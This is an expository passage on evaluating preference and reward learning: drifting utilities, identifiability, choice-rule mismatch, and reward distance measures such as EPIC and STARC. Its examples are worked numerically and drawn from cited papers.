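### Utilities that move

The remaining approach models the agent's weights as taking a small random step between decisions. At each decision, the learner first widens its probability distribution over the weights, because they may have changed, and then updates it on the agent's choice using Bayes' rule.

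Suppose the learner thinks that the first weight exceeds the second by 1, and assumes that each weight takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 between choices. Its uncertainty eventually levels off, once each choice adds as much information as the step removes. After that, one unexpected choice of (0, 1) lowers its estimate of the difference from 1 to about 0.77, and its predicted probability of (1, 0) from 0.73 to 0.68. A learner that believes the utilities are fixed adjusts less the more choices it has seen. The same choice would lower its estimate by about 0.04 after 100 earlier choices and by about 0.004 after 1,000.

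In this simple case, the moving-utility learner behaves much like one with fading weights, but it can also estimate the size of the steps from the data, let some weights move faster than others, and measure its own uncertainty. If it instead assumes that the agent switches among a few fixed sets of weights, it can also recognise old preferences when they return.

A learner has to assume some limit on how the agent's utilities can change. If they could change arbitrarily at every decision, the learner could explain any record perfectly by supposing that the agent always wanted whatever it had just taken, but it could not predict the next choice. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that time-varying rewards make inference more ambiguous, because several rewards may fit at each step. It addresses this by favouring explanations in which the reward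 switches few times, or in which all the rewards share a small set of features.

Researchers who study animals have developed several of these models, because a thirsty mouse stops wanting water once it has drunk enough. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Ashwood and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an animal's reward is a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", each assigning a value to every place. The weights vary smoothly as the animal becomes tired, sated or curious. That model predicted animal behaviour better than earlier ones, but it can't easily represent a goal that changes suddenly, so the 2023 paper proposes a model with discrete switches instead.

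*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also gives each feature a weight that varies over time. It tests its method on simulated agents with known rewards before applying it to mice in a maze and moving freely. It checks the recovered rewards by plotting them, and only where the states are discrete, because the calculation is impractical otherwise. A plot can show that the reward is high in the correct corner of a grid at roughly the correct time. Scoring predictions of the simulated agent's later moves would be a harder test, and would also show how quickly the estimate follows a change.

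### Tests that score predictions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* measures accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated agents. Each agent has between 3 and 15 weights, drawn from −1 to 1, and answers up to 50 questions about which of two cases it prefers. One learner asks questions at random. Two others use active learning, picking the question whose answer should be most informative given the answers so far.

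Before the agent's preferences changed, the active learners always predicted its choices better than learners that asked random questions. How well they predicted afterwards depended on the number of features and when the change happened. In one version, the agent dropped every feature except the one it had cared about most. With five features and a change after 10 answers, the Bayesian active learner was again predicting better than a learner asking random questions within 10 more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, neither active learner did better than random questioning for the rest of the run. Recovery was worst when the agent switched to completely new random weights.

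The likely reason is that an active learner chooses questions about whatever its estimates are least certain of, and after a change that uncertainty is in the wrong places. But each of these learners also fits its weights to all the answers so far, so if preferences change after 30 of 50 answers, most of the answers are still outdated at the end. The experiment therefore shows that choosing questions actively doesn't make up for keeping outdated answers. It leaves open whether active questions would help a learner that uses only a window of recent answers.

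The main experiments in *Right Now, Wrong Then* compare ways of giving older data less weight. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or an automated judge preferred. DPO weights all pairs equally, while the paper's version, NS-DPO, gives older pairs less weight. The score is the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, so it measures how well the model predicts which answer is preferred, but not how accurate its probabilities are.

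The simulation with known weights had 100 time steps with 20 preferences each, and the test used 100 new pairs at step 101. Fading weights and windows both did much better than plain DPO. They reached similar final accuracy, but fading needed fewer training steps. Any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final result.

This insensitivity to γ probably comes from the test's design. The simulated preferences stop rotating after step 66, so they have been stable for over 30 steps by the time of the test. A window of 33 contains only current preferences, and even γ = 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 60 current preferences. A learner can therefore pass by discarding old data, without having to follow a change in progress. Testing at step 50 as well, while the preferences were still rotating, would have shown the lag.

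One of the paper's experiments with a real language model, Llama 2 (2023), tests the methods while preferences are still drifting. Survey answers shift at a constant rate from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over the whole period, and the test uses the final step. NS-DPO ordered more than 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the methods without forgetting. Adding each preference's date to the prompt so that the model could infer the trend made little difference.

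When one automated judge replaced another at a single date, the gap between NS-DPO and plain DPO reached about 20 percentage points if the change came late and reversed most of the preferences. With NS-DPO's discount factor γ set to 0.95, data from after a change at step 81 has about 65% of the weight, although it is only a fifth of the training data. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO did as well as plain DPO, apparently because 10,000 training pairs were enough even with the older ones given less weight.

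However, in the tests where preferences changed from helpful to safe answers, the researchers calculated γ from the time of the change. For a change at step 81, the formula gives 0.76, which reduces the weight of everything before the change to less than 1%. A learner that has to detect the change itself would not have this advantage.

### A test that scores the reward earned

*PEARL* tests an adviser. Its method picks one of four chatbot answers for a user, sees only that user's rating of the answer it picked, and tries to earn high ratings. The data come from 1,500 people who rated answers from 21 language models. After training on half of the data, the experimenters reverse the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite answer becomes the worst. This table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, with half of the users reversed:

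| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best answer | 0.875 |
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Restart when errors are high | 0.621 |
| The same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Fading, γ = 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Always picks the answer with the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Fading, γ = 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
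| No learning after the reversal | 0.541 |

The window covers all the users together. Its 1,000 interactions are spread over 1,500 people, less than one per person on average, so the fact that it barely helped here is weak evidence about a window for a single agent. The experiment also gives each method ten passes through the same interactions, which a real user would not. After one pass, selective forgetting was only 0.004 ahead of the method that always picks the highest prediction, a difference that could easily be chance. With a quarter of the users reversed, it was 0.013 behind at that point.

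Under decelerating drift, three quarters of the users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then settled. Selective forgetting was behind in the first round, with 0.648 against 0.664, but led by 0.641 to 0.605 by round 10. The version without selective forgetting reached 0.639, so nearly all of this lead came from trying out more options.

The need to try out options also makes these scores unsuitable as a test of prediction. In a small simulation with ten users and ten fixed options, the method that always picks the option with the highest predicted rating did worse than random choice after preferences completely reversed, scoring 0.711 against 0.776. It kept choosing its old favourite, received poor ratings, and learned nothing about the other nine options. An observer who watches an agent make its own choices doesn't have this problem. In the experiment with real ratings, that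 method's predictions were almost as well calibrated in the end as those of selective forgetting, although it earned 0.04 less.

The paper plots recovery separately for users whose ratings were reversed and for the others, which is worth doing with any measure because a single line would average the two groups together. The average rating of the reversed users starts near 0.42 and rises to 0.75, while that of the others stays level.

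### A test that scores correct updating

Hossain and colleagues test whether an assistant updates its record of a user when, and only when, it should. Language models write the simulated users' conversations, which run 12 to 20 turns, from a profile and a program that fixes when the preferences change. There are 480 users, and the final test uses 96 of them. The change can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, or it can be a switch of context, where two preferences are each valid in a different setting. Other conversations contain sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints that shouldn't cause an update.

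| Memory system | Real changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Keeps the full history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Neural network trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The two rates together show a trade-off that a single score would hide. A system that favours recent statements follows the largest share of real changes, but it also wrongly follows four in ten false ones. The new system does about two percentage points worse on the first measure and more than 30 points better on the second. Most of that improvement comes from training on labelled examples of real and false changes, as the third row shows.

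The system can keep a preference, add one, replace one, restrict one to a particular setting, hold a claim back until something confirms it, or ask the user, which a passive observer can't do. Asking at most one question in every twelve interactions helped it follow 3.6 percentage points more of the real changes.

The results also differ by the kind of change. The researchers used a separately trained model to score how much worse each system's preferred answer was than the best one available. After an abrupt change, the new system and the one that favours recent statements both fell short by 0.26. After a gradual change, the new system fell short by 0.23 and the other by 0.28. When preferences recurred, the gaps were 0.31 and 0.39. Favouring the latest statement is enough when one preference permanently replaces another, but it discards an old preference that is about to return. The gradual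 changes were still quite quick, taking three to five messages.

These users state their preferences, at least indirectly, so the test gives little evidence about inferring utilities from choices. The new system also learned from conversations generated by the same program as the test, though with different users, topics and language models. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested it, without further training, on HorizonBench, a benchmark other researchers had built with 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months. It was better at resolving contradictions than the system that favours recent statements (0.72 to 0.58), but no better at revising its beliefs (0.78 to 0.79).

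## What correct predictions show about the recovered utilities

The learner that estimated the weights (2, 1) as (3, 2) predicted one kind of choice perfectly with the wrong utilities. The same can happen over a whole record of different choices. If the two attributes of every option in the training record add up to 1, as when the options are ways of splitting a fixed budget, each option has the form (x, 1 − x). The agent with weights (2, 1) and β = 1 gives such an option a utility of 2x + (1 − x) = x + 1, while a learner with weights (0.5, −0.5) gives it x − 0.5. The two utilities always differ by 1.5, which cancels out when the agent compares options, so the learner predicts every choice with exactly the right probability.

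If the agent is now offered a choice between (1, 1) and (0, 0), it takes (1, 1) with probability 0.953, because the options' utilities to it are 3 and 0. The learner gives both options a utility of 0, so it predicts a probability of 0.5. Its expected log loss on this pair is 0.693, while the lowest attainable is 0.191. Weights of (−1, −2) fit the training record just as well but give a predicted probability of 0.047.

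A feature of the utilities is identifiable if the choices and the assumed choice rule together determine it uniquely. In this record, the difference between the weights is identifiable, but their sum is not.

### Features that the choices leave open

Testing on held-out decisions doesn't expose the error if the numbers in each held-out option also add up to 1. The earlier check, in which the tester moves one utility at a time and looks for a choice that changes, also misses it, because the choices stay the same only when both weights move together. A better check for this kind of agent is to list the differences between the options in each decision. Here every difference is a multiple of (1, −1), so adding the same amount to both weights never changes a choice. It can change the choice in a decision between (1, 1) and (0, 0), so including one such decision would help expose the error.

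How a learner handles a feature it can't identify depends on its other assumptions. Of all the weights that fit this record, (0.5, −0.5) are the smallest, so a learner biased toward small weights will settle on them however much data it gets, and will predict 0.5 for (1, 1) against (0, 0). A Bayesian learner with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero will make the same prediction for a better reason, because it averages over many possible sums of the weights. A tester can't tell from the prediction alone whether the learner is uncertain about the agent's preference or has inferred that the agent is indifferent, so it's worth recording the spread of the posterior too.

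Correct predictions also leave the scale of the utilities undetermined, because the logit rule contains β and the utilities only as a product. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves β out of its formulas for this reason. Leaving it out is harmless when predicting one agent under steady conditions. But an agent with weights (4, 2) and β = 0.5 chooses exactly like ours, although it wants both attributes twice as much, so the choices can't show which agent should get something they both want. The scale also matters in tests of changing preferences. If a tester halves β at decision 51 to simulate tiredness, a learner that assumes β = 1 will estimate that the weights have fallen to (1, 0.5).

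A constant utility function fits anything a maximiser does. For sequential problems, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes that every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero. Testing predictions does detect this failure, because under the logit rule a constant function gives all options equal probability and so scores no better than random guessing.

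Sequential problems leave more open than one-shot choices do. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, rely on a theorem that lists every change to a reward function that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given environment. There are three, and they can be combined:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, the bonus for moving between states that cancels out along a route, which came up with the altered maze;
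- redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average.

For an example of redistribution, suppose a shortcut leads through a gate that is open half the time. One reward function gives 4 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, and another gives 2 either way. If the main road is worth 3, an agent with either function takes the road. Noisy choices don't help to separate the two functions, because equal expected values produce equal choice probabilities. But if the gate is later open nine times in ten, the shortcut is worth 3.6 under the first function and still 2 under the second.

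Gleave and colleagues show that shaping and positive rescaling leave the best policies unchanged, whatever the starting point and whatever the actions lead to. If a learner gets the reward wrong only in these ways, its errors don't affect what a maximiser would choose. Redistribution also preserves the best policies, but it is guaranteed to do so only while the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same.

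### Exchanging preferences for biases

More varied problems would settle the budget and gate examples, but they don't help when an observer has to work out both what an agent wants and how it goes wrong. An agent with weights (−2, −1) and β = −1 tends to choose what it wants least. The two minus signs cancel, so for any set of options, its one-shot choices have the same probabilities as those of the agent with weights (2, 1) and β = 1.

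In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes any biases. Any reward function can then explain any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the rewards.

The natural reply is that such explanations are contrived and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the rewards, and find that this doesn't help. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

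1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the agent's behaviour. Running the planner on the rewards gives the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a little more code to become a program for the behaviour.
2. From the behaviour, a little more code gives an absurd explanation. The rewards could all be zero, with a planner that produces this behaviour whatever they are. Or each action the agent takes could have a reward of 1 and every other action 0, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
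3. So the absurd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one possible.
4. Flipping the sign of the true rewards, and making the planner flip it back, also takes very little code. The opposite of what the agent wants is therefore about as simple an explanation as what it does want.

If the observer can't rule out any reward function, acting on a guess is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

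In their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, and that the programming language can briefly express operations like finding a maximum or flipping a sign. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that a full account of human biases would contain a lot of numerical detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula despite long effort.

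The first assumption matters for prediction tests, where the learner sees only part of the behaviour. An explanation with zero rewards is little more than a table of what the agent did. It needs an extra rule to predict a decision that isn't in the table, so a held-out test could well penalise it. The explanation with reversed signs is a more serious problem for a tester because it needs no extra rule and predicts new decisions as accurately as the true one.

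Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. A learner that assumes a positive β also makes one. In a simulation, such as the one with agents that eat donuts against their own plans, the tester knows whether the assumption is correct, but can't learn this from the prediction score.

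### Learning with the wrong choice rule

A less extreme form of the problem arises when the learner's choice rule is reasonable but wrong. Knox and colleagues studied this for a common kind of data, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent acting and picks the better one. Most methods assume that people compare the clips' partial returns, the total reward collected in each. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, or how far the moves in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the first clip has the higher partial return, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

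"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that unlimited choices based on regret, meaning how far behavior falls short of optimal, identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. Choices based on partial return, the sum of rewards in a clip of behavior, may not. Suppose a safe action brings 0, and a risky one brings either a win of 11 or a loss of 10 with equal chances. A person who always prefers the clip with the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. They would rank them the same way if the win were 9, but the risky action's expected value would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, making the safe action better. A learner could therefore predict every choice between these clips and still recommend the wrong action.

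Noise would help here, because the choice frequencies would show the sizes of the differences, but it doesn't help in the next example. An agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. If a learner adds 2 to every reward, the partial returns of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so all its predictions stay the same. Under the learned rewards, the agent gains 1 for every step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

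Knox and colleagues also tested synthetic preferences in 100 generated grid worlds where a van makes deliveries. A program chose between random clips of three moves, with or without noise, and a learner estimated the rewards from its choices. The researchers then measured how well the best policy for the estimated rewards performed under the true rewards. Using regret produced a near-optimal policy in a larger share of the worlds, whatever the number of choices.

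The learner always assumed the same rule that had generated the choices, apart from the noise. The experiment therefore compares how much choices reveal under two rules, regret and partial return, when the learner assumes the right one. To test the effect of assuming a wrong rule, one would have to generate choices by regret and learn from them as if they came from partial return.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines this mismatch. It starts from the fact that both rules apply the logit rule to a sum over the moves in a clip. The learner can therefore fit the choices perfectly by treating each move's shortfall from the best move as if it were the move's reward.

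For example, an agent reaches a fork where the left road leads to a beach worth 5 and the right road to a park worth 4, and it gets the reward on arrival. Turning left has a regret of 0 and turning right a regret of 1. Walking into either place has a regret of 0 because the agent has no other option by then. The learner therefore gives a reward of −1 to turning right and 0 to everything else, and it predicts every choice between clips with the right probability. If the destinations are then swapped, the agent turns right to reach the beach, but the learner predicts left because it still penalizes turning right.

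Knox and colleagues also have some evidence from people. They taught participants the rewards of one delivery task in dollars and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. With the true rewards and only the scale fitted, the average log loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for a coin flip. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the choice rule alone. A tester who assumed partial return and saw only the 0.62 might have looked for an error in the utilities.

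How much the worse rule hurt performance depended on the data. With large enough samples, both rules led to near-optimal policies for this task. But the researchers had added a second batch of clips specifically to help the partial-return learner. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy of random moves.

### Problems that narrow the utilities down

A tester who can choose the decision problem can reduce the range of utility functions that would fit the agent's choices. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that uncertainty helps an observer learn preferences, even though it seems to make the observer's job harder. They study decisions between two options, one of which would be right if the facts were known, such as whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. The best rule is to treat the patient when the probability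 of a heart attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on how the decision maker weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack.

The friend with the umbrella is an example. Getting wet lowers her utility by 0.6 and carrying the umbrella needlessly lowers it by 0.2, so she takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above a threshold of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the forecast were always certain, she would take the umbrella on every wet day and leave it on every dry one, and so would anyone with a threshold between 0 and 1. A learner could then predict all her choices without knowing how she weighs getting wet against carrying the umbrella needlessly. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data from this situation can reveal her threshold.

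If the chance of rain instead varies evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives the number of days needed to get within ε of her threshold with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p · ε),

where p measures how often the chance of rain falls close to her threshold. Here p is 1, so 74 days are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% probability. If days near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to about 740.

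Laidlaw and Russell point out that a learner can predict choices accurately without recovering the utilities accurately. Suppose the learner puts her threshold for carrying an umbrella at a 0.5 chance of rain instead of 0.25, and the chance lies between those values on only one day in a hundred. The learner will predict 99% of her choices correctly. But a threshold of 0.5 implies that she minds getting wet as much as carrying the umbrella for nothing, when she actually minds it three times as much.

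Their results extend to decision makers who ignore some of the evidence, such as a doctor in a hurry who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows what the doctor looks at, it needs about as many decisions as before. If it has to infer that too, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes about four times as many. The proof for this case also needs a further technical condition. These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument because they assume that decision makers make only certain kinds of mistake.

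An agent's choices also don't show its attitude to risk unless the outcomes involve chance. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the rewards are known and that the agent maximises the expected value of some increasing function U of its total reward. If every action has a certain result, the agent chooses the largest total, whatever the shape of U.

Even when outcomes are uncertain, one choice reveals little about an agent's utilities. If U is 0 at nothing and 1 at €100, an agent that takes a sure €50 over an even chance of €100 or nothing shows only that U(50) is at least 0.5. Both 0.55 and 0.9 would fit that choice. But if the chance of winning €100 rises to 70%, an agent with U(50) = 0.55 would gamble and one with U(50) = 0.9 would not. A tester can raise the chance in small steps until the agent switches to the gamble, and the probability at that point equals U(50). As in the umbrella example,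 the choices that determine the utility are those near the point of indifference.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both explain an agent's behaviour in one environment, yet have no best policy in common once the rewards or the results of the actions change. An imitator that performs almost perfectly under one function can fall short by a fixed amount under the other. They also prove that behaviour in many environments can identify U completely. That proof uses the agent's best policies for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities, so it doesn't show how few environments would be enough.

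Fifteen members of the researchers' laboratory said what they would do in a small game with money at stake, and ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. A learner that assumes a player always makes the same choice in the same position would have to treat some of those answers as noise.

### Comparing the estimate with the true utilities

With a known agent, the tester can also compare the learned utilities with the true ones, but the plain distance between them is a poor measure. Skalse and colleagues observe that two reward functions can be very far apart and rank all policies the same way, or very close together and rank them in opposite ways. For example, the weights (2, 1) and (200, 100) are far apart but give the same ranking, while (0.02, 0.01) and (−0.02, −0.01) are close together but give opposite rankings.

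The remedy is to remove the differences that don't matter and then measure what is left. For one-shot choices, these are the scale and any constant added to all utilities, and a correlation ignores both. Gleave and colleagues turn the correlation ρ into a distance,

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 when the two functions agree up to scale and a constant, and 1 when they are exact opposites. The next table gives the distance from the true weights (2, 1) for two sets of options, one in which the attributes vary independently and by the same amount, and one in which they add up to 1.

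| Learned weights | Distance, attributes independent | Distance, attributes add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.58 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 0.95 | 0 |
| (−2, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that a tester who knows the true utilities can still be misled by comparing them with the learned ones only on the kind of options the learner trained on. The zero for (4, 2) is also a reason to report the log loss together with the distance. With β fixed at 1, this learner predicts 0.88 where the true probability is 0.73, and the distance doesn't reflect that error.

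In sequential problems, potential shaping has to go too. Gleave and colleagues' method, called EPIC, replaces the reward for each move from s to s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. In words, it subtracts the average reward for moves that start where this one starts, adds the discounted average for moves that start where this one ends, and then subtracts an overall average. Any shaping bonus cancels out, so functions that differ only by shaping end up the same. EPIC then computes the correlation over a chosen set of moves. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), an exact calculation needs every possible move and is feasible only in small environments, so in larger ones testers have to work from samples.

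Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze with the movable wall. They trained several learners on data from a program with access to the true reward, measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, and then trained new policies on the learned rewards. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except for a large bonus near a spot far from the usual route.

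| Reward | Distance, moves of an expert | Distance, expert and random moves | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, places only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, places and actions | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
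| Mirage | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the learned rewards with small distances also had good returns. The AIRL results are the most relevant to prediction. In the original maze, the imitating policies that AIRL trains alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. So AIRL had copied the behaviour, but new policies trained on the reward it recovered did badly, even with the wall in its original place.

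Mirage shows how much the result depends on which moves the tester includes. An expert never goes near the false goal, so the reward looks perfect when tested only on an expert's moves. Adding random moves exposed the flaw. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all the moves that could plausibly occur and leaving out impossible ones.

They also prove that a small distance limits the damage from acting on the learned reward:

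regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where regret here means the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned function, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K is large if the best policies often make moves that the tester's set rarely includes. The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.9 the distance is multiplied by 160 even before K and ‖R‖ come in, so a distance of 0.06 guarantees very little, though the table suggests that it works well in practice.

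Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC and propose STARC, a family of distances that also removes redistribution. They prove that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives neither under their preferred definition of regret. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked regret more closely than EPIC did.

For testing predictions after a problem changes, though, EPIC has an advantage because, unlike STARC, it doesn't use the probabilities of what actions lead to in one environment. The two rewards for the short cut would have a STARC distance of zero while the gate is open half the time, although they lead to different choices once it is open more often. EPIC can detect this difference. A tester could use STARC to measure how much the errors matter in the present problem and EPIC to check whether they might matter in another. If the altered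 problem is already known, computing the STARC distance there would be simpler.

### New problems and a control without utilities

Comparing recovered utilities with the true ones requires an agent whose utilities are known. Predicting choices after the problem changes does not, so this method can also be used on people. It tests the features that the training problems left undetermined, provided the change affects them. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that infers the order A, C, B. Both orders lead to A while it is available. If A becomes unavailable, an assistant that follows the learned order chooses C, the user's least favourite.

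To find a change that involves the features that the training choices leave undetermined, a tester can fit several utility functions that explain those choices about equally well, then look for a problem on which they disagree. For the budget record, the candidates would include the weights (2, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −2), and a choice between the options (1, 1) and (0, 0) separates all three. A larger budget would not separate them, because the attributes of every option would still add up to the same total.

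A good score may also not depend on the utilities at all. A control that predicts choices without utilities can test this. Lazzati and Metelli mention behavioural cloning, which learns the agent's policy directly from its actions. The simplest version is a table of past choice frequencies. A more flexible one is a neural network that takes a description of the situation and returns a probability for each action. The control should have the same training decisions and information as the learner.

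If the control does as well as the learner on held-out decisions from the old problem, the learner's score on them is no evidence that it has found the agent's utilities. A comparison after the problem changes is better evidence, because the control has no means of predicting how a new obstacle affects the agent. GAIL was the control in the experiment with the disabled ant, where it scored higher than the learner before the change and far lower after it.

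The change has to be large enough to distinguish the learned utility function from a control that ignores the change. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, a roadblock lowered the probability of going right from 0.65 to 0.58. A control that still predicts 0.65 has a log loss only about 0.01 higher per decision than a model that predicts 0.58, a difference a tester could easily miss. If the change had lowered the probability from 0.731 to 0.269, the difference would have been 0.46.

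If a control predicts choices on the old problem better than the learner does, that suggests the agent's behaviour has some regular feature, such as a habit or a bias, that the learner's utilities and choice rule can't represent together. The learner may then have distorted the utilities to fit that feature.

### Acting on the learned utilities

Skalse and colleagues object to test sets because a good score holds only for the kind of data in the test. Acting on the learned utilities changes the kind of data, because maximising a function means seeking out the options it rates highest, including any it rates too highly.

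Suppose a shop has 1,000 products, and the learner has the right utilities for 999 of them but rates the remaining one, which is worthless, above all the others. If the tester scores choices between random pairs of products, the worthless product appears in 0.2% of the pairs. The learner therefore correctly predicts at least 99.8% of the choices of an agent that always takes the better product. But an assistant that uses these utilities to pick the best product will buy the worthless one every time. Mirage is the same kind of error in a maze.

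Lost expected utility reveals such errors if the assistant can choose from the full range of options. In the budget example, suppose the assistant can pick any option with both attributes between 0 and 1. The best is (1, 1), with a true utility of 3. Weights of (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −2) both score perfectly on the training problem, but an assistant with the first picks (1, 0) and loses 1, while an assistant with the second picks (0, 0) and loses 3, the largest possible loss. If each option's attributes still had to add up to 1, both assistants would pick (1, 0), the best option available, and lose nothing.

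This measure can miss errors that matter for prediction, as it did with the Aalborg learner that earned nearly all the attainable utility but mispredicted many of the agent's earlier decisions. In sequential problems, it also takes a lot of computation, and poor planning can distort the result, as it did in the altered mazes. Like the other checks, it covers only the problems on which the tester uses it.

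### Whether there is anything beyond the choices

All these checks depend on the assumption that one utility function is right and others that predict equally well are wrong. A follower of revealed preference theory, which identifies preferences with choices, would reject this assumption. On this view, a utility function is a summary of what an agent chooses, so if two functions summarise the choices equally well, there is no further fact about which one the agent really has. A tester who calls one of them an error would then be mistaking a label in the program for a preference.

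The objection is strong against some of the comparisons above. If the utilities will only be used to predict this agent's choices, a learner should not lose marks for reporting (4, 2) with β = 0.5. EPIC and STARC in effect apply the same reasoning to the differences that they remove.

It is much weaker against the budget example. The functions with weights (2, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) agree on the recorded choices but disagree about the choice between (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the agent was never offered. The agent would take (1, 1) about 95% of the time, and that is a fact about its choices even if nobody observes them. A defender of revealed preference can accept this by counting the choices the agent would make as well as those it has made. But a learner has data only on the choices the agent has made, so it can still be wrong about preferences as the defender defines them.

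Advice raises a harder problem, because two agents can make the same choices and want opposite things. An agent with weights (2, 1) and β = 1 would make the same choices as one with weights (−2, −1) and β = −1, whatever the options. But an assistant choosing between (1, 1) and (0, 0) for them should give (1, 1) to the first and (0, 0) to the second. The defender can reply that an agent which reliably takes (1, 1) wants (1, 1), and that it is meaningless to say it wants the opposite. That rule is sensible, and most people would follow it here, but it is an assumption about how choices relate to wishes that the choices alone don't justify.

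The rule is also less convincing for more familiar mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann say that revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail. Someone who means to save money every month but never does would get opposite advice from an assistant that treats the spending as a preference and one that treats it as a mistake. Both assistants could predict next month's spending equally well.

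## From simulated agents to people and language models

A good result on simulated agents could mean that the software works, that the method works when its assumptions hold, or that the method works on a particular population. These claims need different evidence, and simulation can support only the first two.

To check that the software computes what its designers intended, the tester can use agents that follow the learner's own model. From the two sets of 100 choices in the earlier example, a likelihood learner should return weights of about 1.99 and 0.99. If it returns them the other way round, somebody has mixed up the columns. If the tester draws 200 agents from a Bayesian learner's prior, about 180 of the learner's 90% intervals for a weight should contain the true value. If fewer than about 170 do, there is probably a bug.

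Correct software can still fail to recover utilities if the choices provide too little information about them, as with the options that split a fixed budget. A tester can show that the method works when its assumptions hold by running a recovery test, which simulates choices from known utilities and checks whether the learner recovers them. The simulated agents should face the same decisions, and the same number of them, as the people in the planned study. If a survey will ask each person 20 questions, a simulation with 2,000 questions per agent gives little evidence about whether the survey can recover people's utilities.

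Only data from a population can show that the method works on that population. The best evidence is accurate prediction of held-out choices, especially after the problem changes and when compared with a control that has no utilities. Hess and van Cranenburgh's mixture model did about as well as a simpler one on simulated travellers but worse on real ones. Simulations are still useful when a learner fails with people. If the learner succeeded on simulated agents, a bug or a shortage of data is a less likely explanation, and the assumptions about people are more likely to be at fault.

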